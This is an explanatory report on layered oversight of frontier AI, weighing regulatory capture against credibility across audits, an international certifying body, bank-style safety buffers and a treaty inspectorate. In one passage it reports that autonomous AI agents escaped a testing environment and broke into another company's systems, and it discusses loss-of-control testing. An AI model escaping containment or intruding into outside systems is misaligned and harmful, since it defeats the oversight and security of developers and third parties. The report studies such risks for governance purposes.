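# Layered institutions for overseeing advanced AI, and how they trade resistance to capture against credibility

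## What layered oversight is, and what capture and credibility mean

Layered oversight of advanced AI means dividing the work of checking AI developers among several bodies. A legislature might write the safety rules, a public agency approve the auditors, private firms inspect the companies, a regulator decide whether a model may run, and a court impose the fines. An *oversight layer* is a body or level of government with its own task and decision. These layers oversee *frontier developers*, the companies or state projects that build the most capable models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

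Supporters of layered oversight hope to stop any single company or government from controlling the whole system for its own benefit. But an overseer that stays independent of developers may know too little about what they are doing, and one with little power of its own may not be taken seriously. Proposals for AI oversight differ largely in how they handle this tension.

### Why people want a check from outside

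Frontier developers already test their own models, and they know more about those models than anyone else does. Brundage and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because developers cannot foresee every way their systems will affect the outside world and also have a conflict of interest. A company that competes on capability and speed decides when its own product is too risky to release, and its safety staff can face pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Safety checks also take time and money, so developers that run them fall behind if others don't. This could lead to *unsafe racing*, in which developers or states cut safety work for fear of losing ground.

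Some evidence suggests that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed. Those developers were cooperating, however, so these cases are weak evidence that testing would help with a developer that does not want problems found.

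In July 2026, it came to light that autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked for six days in OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. California's law on frontier developers defines reportable incidents so narrowly that OpenAI did not have to report this one.

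In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with access like that of employees. Illinois had already passed a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes both developments and cites a poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards, even if that slowed AI development. Such polls show a demand for outside checks, but they are much less informative about which institution people would trust to run them.

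### Five tasks and four levels

Any oversight system has to assign five tasks, whether to one body or several. The first is to set the rules, including what test result counts as a failure. The second is to accredit the auditors. *Accreditation* is a formal statement that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent enough to do its work, whereas *certification* is a formal statement that a company, a system or a state meets a set standard. The third task is *verification*, which means checking whether a developer's or a state's claims are true and whether it is keeping to the agreed rules. The usual tool is an *audit*, a structured examination of a developer's systems and practices by someone outside it, ending in a reported finding. The fourth task is to decide what happens to the model after the finding, and the fifth is to penalise a developer that broke the rules or ignored the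 decision.

Kalkar and colleagues separate verifying AI systems from deciding what to do about the results. They write about independent verification organisations (IVOs), private expert bodies that a public authority approves to assess AI systems. Their first principle is that an IVO's findings are "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide how to respond. Verifying and deciding are easy to conflate because a failed test seems to call for an obvious response. The other principles also separate roles: those who set rules should not apply them, those who apply rules should not police themselves, and those who pay for evaluations should not control them.

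The case for this separation is that an auditor who cannot stop a product has less reason to fear the consequences of an honest report, and a company has less to gain by pressuring that auditor. The drawback is that a finding must pass through several bodies before it stops a product, so an accurate audit changes little if the last regulator does nothing. Kalkar and colleagues also point out that many of the bodies their scheme needs do not exist yet, or have no mandate for this work.

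The tasks can sit at four levels, and most proposals mix them.

| Task | Company | Private body | National regulator | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Internal safety policy | Industry or professional standards | Binding regulations | Standards agreed among states |
| Accrediting auditors | Company simply picks its own | Non-profit accreditor | Public licensing agency | Common criteria for auditors or inspectors |
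| Verifying | Internal safety team | Audit firm or IVO | Government testing institute | Inspectorate |
| Deciding | Executives or board | Certifier grants or refuses a certificate | Regulator permits or forbids use | Body declares a state or project compliant or not |
| Penalising | Discipline of staff | Loss of certificate or membership | Fines, orders, court action | Loss of standing, trade measures by member states |

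Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argue that a state that regulates only its own companies may fail to protect even its own residents, because people can use AI products across borders and accidents and misuse can cross borders too. States also have a reason to regulate domestic developers lightly, because they want the economic and military advantages of leading in AI. Ho and colleagues think an international body could take on tasks including setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts the proposals for new bodies into seven models, only one of which has the function of enforcing standards or restrictions. The others cover work such as building scientific consensus, coordinating policy or sharing benefits.

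Becker, Dörfler and Gehring (2018) observe in *Credible commitment without independent regulatory agent* that the member states of international institutions rarely give up control over regulatory decisions. An international layer may therefore get authority to write standards and collect reports more easily than authority to refuse approval.

### Capture, and how it happens

The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement of capture in 1971: "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". He had in mind established firms that use regulation to keep out competitors. Later scholars widened the idea to include firms that want weaker rules, or none. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Stigler and argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

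Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture as industry influence that leads to a policy outcome against the public interest. A company does not capture a regulator just by explaining its technology. Regulators need that knowledge, and some industry participation improves the rules. Layered oversight needs a slightly wider definition, because a government can misuse an overseer as well as a company can. Here, *capture* means that an overseer serves the interest of one actor, whether a company, an industry or a government, instead of its mandate.

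Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call it weak when undue influence makes a regulation less useful than it could be but still better than nothing, and strong when the public would be better off without the regulation. Suppose a safety rule brings benefits worth 100 and costs 40. If industry influence removes 30 of the benefits, the rule still yields a net gain of 30, which is weak capture. If influence removes 70, the rule does a net harm of 10, which is strong capture. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, because they found little solid evidence of it in the cases they reviewed. If they are right, signs of influence over an AI overseer are usually a reason to repair it rather than abolish it.

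*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models of revolving doors, lobbying through information, and coercion. Of the many routes to capture that researchers have described, five matter most for AI oversight.

Money is the most familiar source of capture. An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. A public agency can have a similar reason if its budget depends on the industry or on politicians the industry supports.

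Jobs are a second route to capture. Officials who hope to work for a developer later may avoid making enemies there, and staff who come from a developer may bring old loyalties. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. Such a move does not prove that anyone made a bad decision, but it gives outsiders a reason to wonder, which matters for credibility even when the official acted properly.

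Overseers also depend on the developers they oversee for information. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and how researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. A developer can use that control to steer an audit without paying or threatening anyone. When Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, the most commonly mentioned channel of industry influence was agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews. Information management came up in nine. Dependence alone is not capture, though. Moss and Carpenter discuss work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that in very complex fields a regulator may rely on industry, and appear to favour it, while still doing the best it can for the public.

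Regulators can also come to share the outlook of the firms they regulate, which scholars call cultural capture. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviews 39 studies and defines the term as social and psychological processes that pull regulators' beliefs and behaviour towards those of the firms and marginalise other viewpoints. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them share friends, former employers and ideas about risk with developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues worry that this could produce a monoculture. Rules about shareholdings will not detect it, since an evaluator with no financial conflict of interest can still overlook the same things as the developer.

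A government can control an overseer through appointments, budgets and orders. Moss and Carpenter cite a study by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer of the US agency for mine safety, in which political appointees measurably affected enforcement, beyond the industry's influence. Some political control is legitimate, since elected governments are supposed to direct public agencies, but it is hard to make an overseer answer to a government without making it the government's instrument. Control turns into capture when the government has a stake in the outcome, for example as a customer for the model, and uses the overseer to protect that stake.

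Two studies examine capture in AI policy. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of what they regard as mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles, and they describe companies and governments as acting together. They note that their study does not measure how much capture takes place. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many were uneasy about the level of industry influence. These findings are compatible. The routes to capture are in use, but it is much harder to show that they have made a particular decision worse.

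If an accreditor, an auditor and a regulator all rely on the same developer for information, or all answer to the same minister, one actor can capture several layers at once. This is called *common-cause capture*, and it is the main reason the number of layers is a poor guide to how well a system is protected.

### Three meanings of credibility

People call an overseer credible for different reasons, and an institution can be credible in one sense while failing in another.

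A *credible finding* gives an outsider good reason to change what they believe. Its credibility depends on how the overseer reached it as well as on whether it is true. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report 94% accuracy. The first introduced the system through a randomised trial, records every case in which a doctor overrules it, and keeps data that others can check. The second has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend a confident decision to keep using the system. Srivastava and Sah add that higher-stakes decisions should require more confidence, and that decision-makers should set the threshold beforehand.

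A *credible sanction* is a penalty that potential rule-breakers expect the authorities to impose. The size of the penalty is only part of what deters them. A regulator may have the legal power to shut down a model that the army relies on, but a developer has little reason to fear that power if it doubts the regulator would use it. Excellent audits do not solve this problem, because everyone may agree that a model is unsafe and still expect no penalty.

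Credibility can also mean that people expect rules to last. This is difficult because a policy that looks best when a government announces it may no longer look best when the government has to apply it, a problem economists call time inconsistency. *The Same, But Different* (Gilardi, 2007) explains this with privatised utilities. A government promises investors fair regulation so that they will build power stations. Once they have built them and cannot take the money back, the government is tempted to change the terms. Investors who expect this will not invest. One remedy is to give the decision to an independent agency that does not share the temptation.

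The remedy works only if the government cannot easily take the independence back. Gilardi reports a consensus among scholars of central banks that delegation adds nothing to credibility if politicians can reverse it at will. Some scholars of regulation argue instead that an independent agency is partly redundant where the political system already makes policy hard to change. Gilardi's own data on Western Europe fit both views, since central banks were more independent in countries where many political actors could block change, and regulatory agencies were more independent where few could.

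The same problem can arise with AI. For example, a government might announce that no model may run if it fails certain safety tests. Two years later, a domestic developer has a model that fails, and a foreign rival is close behind. If developers expect the government to grant an exception then, they have less reason to spend money on passing the tests now.

### What independence can cost: an example with numbers

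An auditor that is independent of developers is less likely to be captured, which should make its findings more credible. But independence can also leave the auditor without the access it needs to find anything. A small calculation shows how the two effects compare.

Suppose that 80% of models are safe. An honest auditor passes every safe model and also passes, by mistake, a share *f* of the unsafe ones. With probability *c* the auditor is captured, in which case it passes everything. An outsider who hears that a model has passed should then believe that it is safe with probability

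P(safe | pass) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2[*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*]).

The term in square brackets is the share of unsafe models that pass, whether because of capture or error. For example, 800 of 1,000 models might be safe and 200 unsafe. An auditor with good access and no risk of capture (*f* = 0.1, *c* = 0) passes the 800 safe models and 20 unsafe ones, so 800 of the 820 passes (97.6%) are deserved.

| Auditor | *c* | *f* | Unsafe models passed, out of 200 | Chance that a passed model is safe |
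|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good access, no capture | 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 97.6% |
| Good access, some risk of capture | 0.3 | 0.1 | 74 | 91.5% |
| Poor access, no capture | 0 | 0.6 | 120 | 87.0% |
| Certain capture | 1 | any | 200 | 80.0% |

If the auditor is certain to be captured, a pass leaves the outsider's confidence unchanged at 80%. Of the two auditors in the middle, the one with poor access is completely honest, yet its approval is less informative than that of the one with good access, which has a 30% chance of being captured. With these figures, the auditor with good access remains more informative until its chance of capture passes about 56%. Giving up access to gain independence can therefore lower an auditor's credibility.

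The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If poor access raised *f* only to 0.3, the honest outsider would come out ahead. Goyal and colleagues found in experiments that the value of deeper access varies with the task. It mattered a great deal for catching a developer that manipulated the evidence, but for measuring unfairness between groups it mattered less than extra data and computing power. The 80% starting point affects the size of the gaps but not the ranking. If only half of all models were safe, the first three figures in the last column would fall to 90.9%, 73.0% and 62.5%.

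Other assumptions are more fragile. Real auditors fail some safe models, capture is seldom total, and safety is not a yes-or-no property. The example also gives every auditor the same mix of models, although developers with something to hide would choose a lenient auditor if they could. It assumes that outsiders know *c*, but in practice they guess, so an honest auditor whom the public thinks has a 30% chance of being captured is believed no more than one that really has that chance. The example covers only one auditor and the first sense of credibility. With several layers, the result depends on whether the same actor can capture them together.

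### A test case

One situation is useful for comparing the designs because it puts them under pressure from two sides. A frontier developer has a new model that has failed a loss-of-control test, which checks whether the model will stay within the limits its operators set, for instance by letting them monitor it and shut it down. The developer wants to use the model anyway because it has spent heavily on it and fears its competitors. Its home government also wants to use the model, perhaps for cyber defence or intelligence. The two actors with the most power over any national overseer therefore both want the model used.

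Parts of this scenario have already occurred. In June 2026, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the US defence secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its guardrails on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the department was testing other developers' models as replacements. Udinmwen (2026), in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, reported on documents suggesting that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a system that would turn down fewer requests. In August, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, wrote that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures while the companies proposed ideas that would keep federal contracts flowing. Although none of these reports concerns a model that had failed a loss-of-control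 test, they show that a government can be an eager customer with strong views about safeguards, and that it has ways to penalise a developer for disagreeing.

For each design, the test case raises three practical questions.

If only the developer's own staff ran the test, people outside the company may never learn of the failure. An embedded evaluator would probably learn of it but might be unable to publish it. A government testing institute would know, but could be ordered to keep the result secret for national security reasons.

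The layers of oversight differ in what they can block. A private auditor can refuse to sign a report, but this stops the model only if a rule requires the signature. A national regulator may be able to forbid a company to use a model but have no power over the armed forces. An international body could declare that a state is breaking an agreement, but the state would still control the building where the model runs.

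The developer can pressure the auditor by threatening to take its business elsewhere. The government can pressure the regulator by replacing its head, cutting its budget or changing the law. Other states are harder for either of them to pressure, although a powerful government can threaten to leave the agreement.

The formula from the audit example applies whether the auditor was captured from the start or gave way only after the model failed. If *c* is the chance that pressure turns a failure into a pass, the same share of unsafe models gets through either way. An overseer that has worked honestly for years can therefore still have a high *c* for the one model that its government badly wants.

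## An international body that certifies states, which then regulate developers

A national regulator may give in to its own government when that government badly wants a model. One remedy is for other countries to check the regulator. Under *jurisdictional certification*, an international body examines how well each state oversees its AI developers and certifies the states that do it properly. The states still license, inspect and punish companies themselves. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed plan of this kind for an International AI Organization (IAIO).

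### Why oversee states rather than companies?

National regulation can hold all the developers in one country to the same minimum, but it can't stop another country from attracting developers with weaker rules. Trager and colleagues fear that states would then race to the bottom. Inspecting companies would not fix this, because even if an inspector proved that a model was dangerous, the model could stay in use if its home state had no law against it or did not enforce one. Finding such failures requires examining the state as well as the company.

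States also have powers that international bodies lack. A national regulator can revoke a licence, search an office or take a company to court, and it can act within days. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the process is slow and highly political.

Trager and colleagues favor this design mainly because it protects secrets. Testing a frontier model seriously may require access to its internal workings and to the methods that produced it. Few governments would show these to inspectors from rival countries, and some scholars believe that states have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Under the IAIO plan, only the home regulator inspects the developer, and the international body examines the regulator, an arrangement Trager and colleagues call a firewall.

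They limit the plan to civilian AI, which they define as all AI except that built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They expected private companies to lead development and thought arms control would take much longer to negotiate.

### How the IAIO would work

The IAIO would first write minimum standards with national regulators and companies. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which each state must license models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. A model would need a licence if it was trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). The company training it would need a separate licence, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Large data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 specialised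 chips, would also need a licence and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

IAIO staff would then check that each state had put the standards into law and that its regulator had the capacity to enforce them. A state without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, although the state would still impose any penalties. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once argued for outside inspection by saying that a sign in a lift would not be very reassuring if it stated that the owner of the house had inspected the lift.

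A certified state would get access to members' markets. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. If a carmaker in a certified country designed its brakes with a model from an uncertified one, other members could refuse the cars. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods, so governments would have to develop their trade controls further. They think the restrictions would be lawful under world trade rules, which allow safety and national security measures that are not disguised protectionism.

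International penalties often fail because each country would rather let another take on the burden of imposing them. To address this, the plan includes an option to certify only states that have already written the trade restrictions into their own law. Enforcement then happens by default, and a government that wants to spare an ally has to change its law first. However, such an agreement is harder to start and could unravel if a few large markets left.

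Trager and colleagues leave open who would run the IAIO. It could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership of governments and private groups. They suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. Reserved seats would give leading AI states a reason to join, but also a say over their own certification.

The firewall also makes it harder for the IAIO to set a good threshold for computation. To do so, it needs to know how efficient the latest training methods are, which leading states want to hide. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could sometimes consider a standard that a state recommends without a full technical explanation. Other members would then have to trust the state that has the most to gain from a convenient standard.

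### Three bodies that already examine states

The plan models the IAIO on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). It also borrows from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering and terrorist financing.

| Body | Who examines a state | Who decides on the rules | What others learn | What other states can do |
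|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | ICAO audit teams | A council elected by member states, by two-thirds majority | A published report on the state's level of compliance | Ban its airlines |
| IMO | Auditors drawn from other member states | Member states, with one vote each | Audit findings that other states use in their own enforcement | Delay, detain or turn away its ships |
| FATF | Experts from other members | Members, by consensus | A published evaluation and, for weak performers, a place on the "grey" or "black" list | Treat its banks and payments with more suspicion |

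ICAO and the IMO cannot punish anyone. ICAO audits a state's system for overseeing aviation, and national authorities decide what to do about the result. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses for itself whether other countries can meet ICAO standards, and it can ban the airlines of a country that fails. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if their requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. Since each country controls its own airspace, a state that wants to avoid penalties has to satisfy several foreign regulators, and winning a vote at ICAO would not be enough. National authorities can also act quickly. In 2015, the UK stopped all flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh airport after a flight from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

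A FATF listing, by contrast, is a joint decision. Trager and colleagues note that consensus tends to give powerful states more influence in practice, so a well-connected country may be harder to list than an isolated one. FATF's assessors compare a country's laws with 40 recommendations and also judge how well the system works, using 11 "immediate outcomes". The IAIO plan copies this assessment of effectiveness.

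As evidence that such systems work, Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. This is weak support for auditing states, because aircraft and navigation improved enormously over the same period and ICAO began its universal audits only in 1999. The figures for FATF are more relevant. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Examination and listing probably pushed governments to change their rules. It is much less clear whether they reduced money laundering, which, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can measure well.

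### A looser version, modelled on bank supervision

Bank regulators coordinate without certifying each other's countries. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes common standards, and national supervisors such as the US Federal Reserve apply them. Its Basel III rules, written after the 2008 financial crisis, require banks to hold more capital when they take more risk. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar system for models that developers use internally. These models are often more capable than public ones, and most regulation does not cover them.

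In the first part of Mehta's system, company testers, outside researchers and government institutes would report to a national coordinator any dangerous capabilities, signs of loss of control, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's training. The coordinator would rank the reports by severity and pass each one to a group of experts on that threat. These groups would have plans ready, such as cutting a model off from the network. The coordinator would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as the same trick defeating two developers' safeguards within a short time.

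The second part is a set of safety buffers, which are precautions that grow with the risk. Three measures determine their size:

- *Effective Compute-at-Risk* (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computation used in training by a score for the model's autonomy and a score for its reach, each between 0 and 1.
- *Cumulative Red-Team Hours* (CRTH) counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model fail. An hour counts for less if the tester is not independent or has limited access.
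- The *Alignment Robustness Score* (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta works through an invented example, an internal research agent trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its autonomy score is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The central estimate is therefore

ECAR = 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

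The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so on this estimate the model would escape it. But Mehta uses the upper end of each range, so that secrecy costs the developer something:

ECAR = 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

That puts the model in the strictest tier. Mehta blames the developer's incomplete disclosure of which tools the agent can use, but fuller disclosure on that point alone would not have changed the tier. With autonomy at 0.70 and reach still at 0.25, ECAR would be 5.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over the threshold.

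The second measure asks whether the model has had enough testing for its tier.

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team, full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors, able to retrain the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI institute, able only to send it queries | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
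| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The example requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the model is 412 short. The national institute could make up the difference with 1,030 more hours of queries, or with 412 hours if the developer gave it full access. This gives the developer a reason to grant independent testers full access. The model's ARS of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. As a result, the developer would have to isolate the model from most of the network, stop it from writing code into company systems, give it no new users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation. These thresholds and weights are placeholders that a pilot scheme would have to replace.

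Mehta's coordinators would be national. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security might receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation might assess them, while the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office would do the equivalent work in their own jurisdictions. They would share a reporting format and sign mutual-recognition agreements, so that British officials, for example, could rely on an American assessment done to the common standard without repeating it. Mehta leaves the details for later work, but thinks that agreement between the US, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would be enough to discourage developers from choosing jurisdictions for their weak rules.

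This version needs no new organisation with power over states, so governments could start it sooner. It also has less force, because there is no certificate to withdraw and a coordinator that doubts a foreign counterpart can do little except stop accepting its work. Neither US agency has the authority to demand these reports, so Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot.

The comparison with banks is also imperfect, as Mehta discusses. An auditor can check a bank's balance sheet, but AI capability has no equivalent accounts. Investors constantly reprice a bank's risk and a central bank can rescue it in an emergency, whereas nobody can undo the spread of a misaligned system. Banks have also learned to choose assumptions that make their risks look smaller, and developers could do the same with their scores. Mehta proposes publishing a standardised score next to the developer's own. The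 autonomy and reach scores are also relative to the most extreme system in the industry, so if a rival deploys something more autonomous, the ECAR of every other model falls even though none of them has become safer.

### How far governments have moved

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. This comes close to the first half of the IAIO plan, but does not include certifying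 states or restricting trade with those that fall short.

The number of signatory countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Germany, Canada and Singapore had signed, but the US, China, the UK, Japan and India had not.

The UK has since begun its own effort. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham wanted nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Burnham plans to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes reported in *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027* (2026) that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Krasodomski argues in *How the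 UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the effort needs both the US and China on board.

The British government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), whereas Trager and colleagues assumed that leading states would set up domestic regulators first and then harmonise them. The British approach might help the UK avoid rules that clash with those of its partners, but an international body will have little to certify there until the UK has a regulator with legal powers over developers.

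Technical cooperation has gone further. In 2024, governments launched a network of national AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies backed its work in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. The signatories included the UK, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They said the network could help make test results comparable across countries, and they agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. An IAIO or a group of mutually recognising coordinators would need common tests of this kind. But the network is a forum for measurement and cannot certify or penalise states. Neither the US nor the Chinese government signed the declaration.

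### Can a state comply only on paper?

The main objection to certifying states is that a government could pass every law the IAIO asks for and open a regulator's office, then tell the staff not to cause trouble for its leading developer. Foreign examiners would still find the right laws and a plausible organisation chart. There are signs that states do set up rules and offices before they can check what developers are doing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential government work, and it does not show that any of these governments is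 acting in bad faith.

Trager and colleagues would answer that the IAIO's examiners are supposed to judge results as well as laws, as FATF's do. The IAIO could also keep a record of who owns the most powerful chips and compare it with what a state reports. States with strong technical agencies could make their own assessments, as the FAA does in aviation, so a lenient verdict from the IAIO would not be final.

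These measures would probably catch a state with no working regulator, but it would be much harder to catch a competent regulator that makes an exception for one favoured company. Aviation regulators get frequent, public evidence of their failures because crashes are hard to hide. If an AI regulator approves every model it sees, the models may be safe or the regulator may be timid, and years could pass without visible evidence either way. To tell the difference, examiners would have to read the test results behind individual decisions, including the failures, which the firewall prevents them from seeing. The firewall makes the plan acceptable to leading states, but it also makes it easier for them to appear to comply without actually doing so. This is a strong argument for letting an international inspectorate into data centres directly, despite the risk to secrets.

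### One central body or many?

The IAIO would centralise standards and certification while leaving enforcement to states. Scholars were debating how much to centralise AI governance before the IAIO was proposed. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other international agreements.

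They found that a central body tends to have more influence and to prevent contradictions. For example, from 1987 the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged industry to use hydrofluorocarbons, even though these are powerful greenhouse gases that climate negotiators wanted to reduce, and states took decades to resolve the conflict. A single forum is also cheaper to take part in, which matters to small countries and civil society groups that cannot afford to send experts to many meetings.

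However, central bodies are slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Central bodies also face a choice between broad membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the US could join without a Senate vote, but the US later left. States may also be stuck with a central body that turns out badly, which Cihon and colleagues think could be worse than having none.

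Cihon and colleagues see a risk of capture whether there is one institution or many. A single institution gives lobbyists one target, which lowers their costs. When there are many, only powerful companies and states can afford to send people to all of them. Actors can also choose whichever forum suits them best. The US has led most successful moves of this kind, they note, but frustrated campaigners have also used the tactic, for example when they left a deadlocked forum to negotiate the treaty banning landmines. In 2020 the three scholars recommended watching whether the scattered efforts on AI began to fit together before deciding to centralise them.

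Trager and colleagues accept much of this and suggest starting with a small group of willing states. They also point out that some bodies have formed quickly. Fifty-two governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month in 1944. But ICAO's members shared an interest in safe air travel, and Trager and colleagues doubt that the great powers' interests in AI are as well aligned. The list of countries that stayed out of the September statement supports that doubt. A small group could still agree on good standards, but without the states where most frontier developers are based, those standards will mostly bind countries with few such developers to regulate.

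### The test case

Suppose that the developer whose model failed a loss-of-control test is based in a certified state, and that its government wants the model too.

The home regulator would know about the failure because its licensing rules require an evaluation, but the IAIO would not automatically learn of it. The IAIO's next examination might be years away, and its examiners would see only part of the record. If they read 10 of the regulator's last 50 decisions at random, they would have a 20% chance of seeing this one. A whistleblower or a foreign intelligence service might reveal the failure sooner.

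If the government brings work on the model under its direct authority for intelligence or cyber defence, the model is no longer civilian AI and the IAIO has no jurisdiction over it. The government could therefore escape the system without breaking any rule by reclassifying the project. If the developer also sells the model to ordinary customers, those sales remain under IAIO standards, and a regulator that allows them puts the state's certificate at risk.

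The IAIO could then withdraw the certificate, but it could not switch off the model. A small state with one promising developer would probably back down rather than lose access to foreign chips and customers. But cutting off a leading AI state would also hurt other members, which rely on its models and perhaps its chips. That state may also sit on the IAIO's board, and it can threaten to leave the organization. If trade restrictions are already part of members' domestic law, their governments would at least have to act publicly to spare it, though they might well do so.

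In Mehta's version, the failed test could tighten controls on the model immediately, because stricter buffers apply once a model crosses a danger threshold the coordinator has already set. A group of experts independent of the developer would receive the report. But the coordinator is an agency of the home government, and in the American version the most serious cases go to the National Security Council, which advises the president. An official there may be among those who want the model. Mehta recognises that a government could misuse the coordinator and proposes an oversight board and judicial review, but both would operate within the same state. Foreign coordinators could refuse to recognise the coordinator's later assessments if someone told them what had happened.

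## A treaty inspectorate that checks chips and data centres directly

The certification plan keeps foreign examiners out of data centres, so a state could pass its examination while secretly exempting a favoured developer. A treaty inspectorate would send in its own staff to count chips, check how developers were using them, and confirm that developers had run the tests the treaty required. Most proposals take the IAEA as their model because its inspectors visit nuclear plants and measure the material themselves.

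### Why rivals might want inspectors

The case for an inspectorate is strongest between the US and China, because neither is likely to trust the other's regulators. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes how Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to apply even national law consistently. Chinese officials can point out that American agencies answer to an administration that buys AI from the companies they oversee. A certificate based on the work of either country's regulators would do little to reassure the other.

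In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) adds the condition that each side needs enough confidence that the other is also holding back. A simple game shows how much confidence each side needs.

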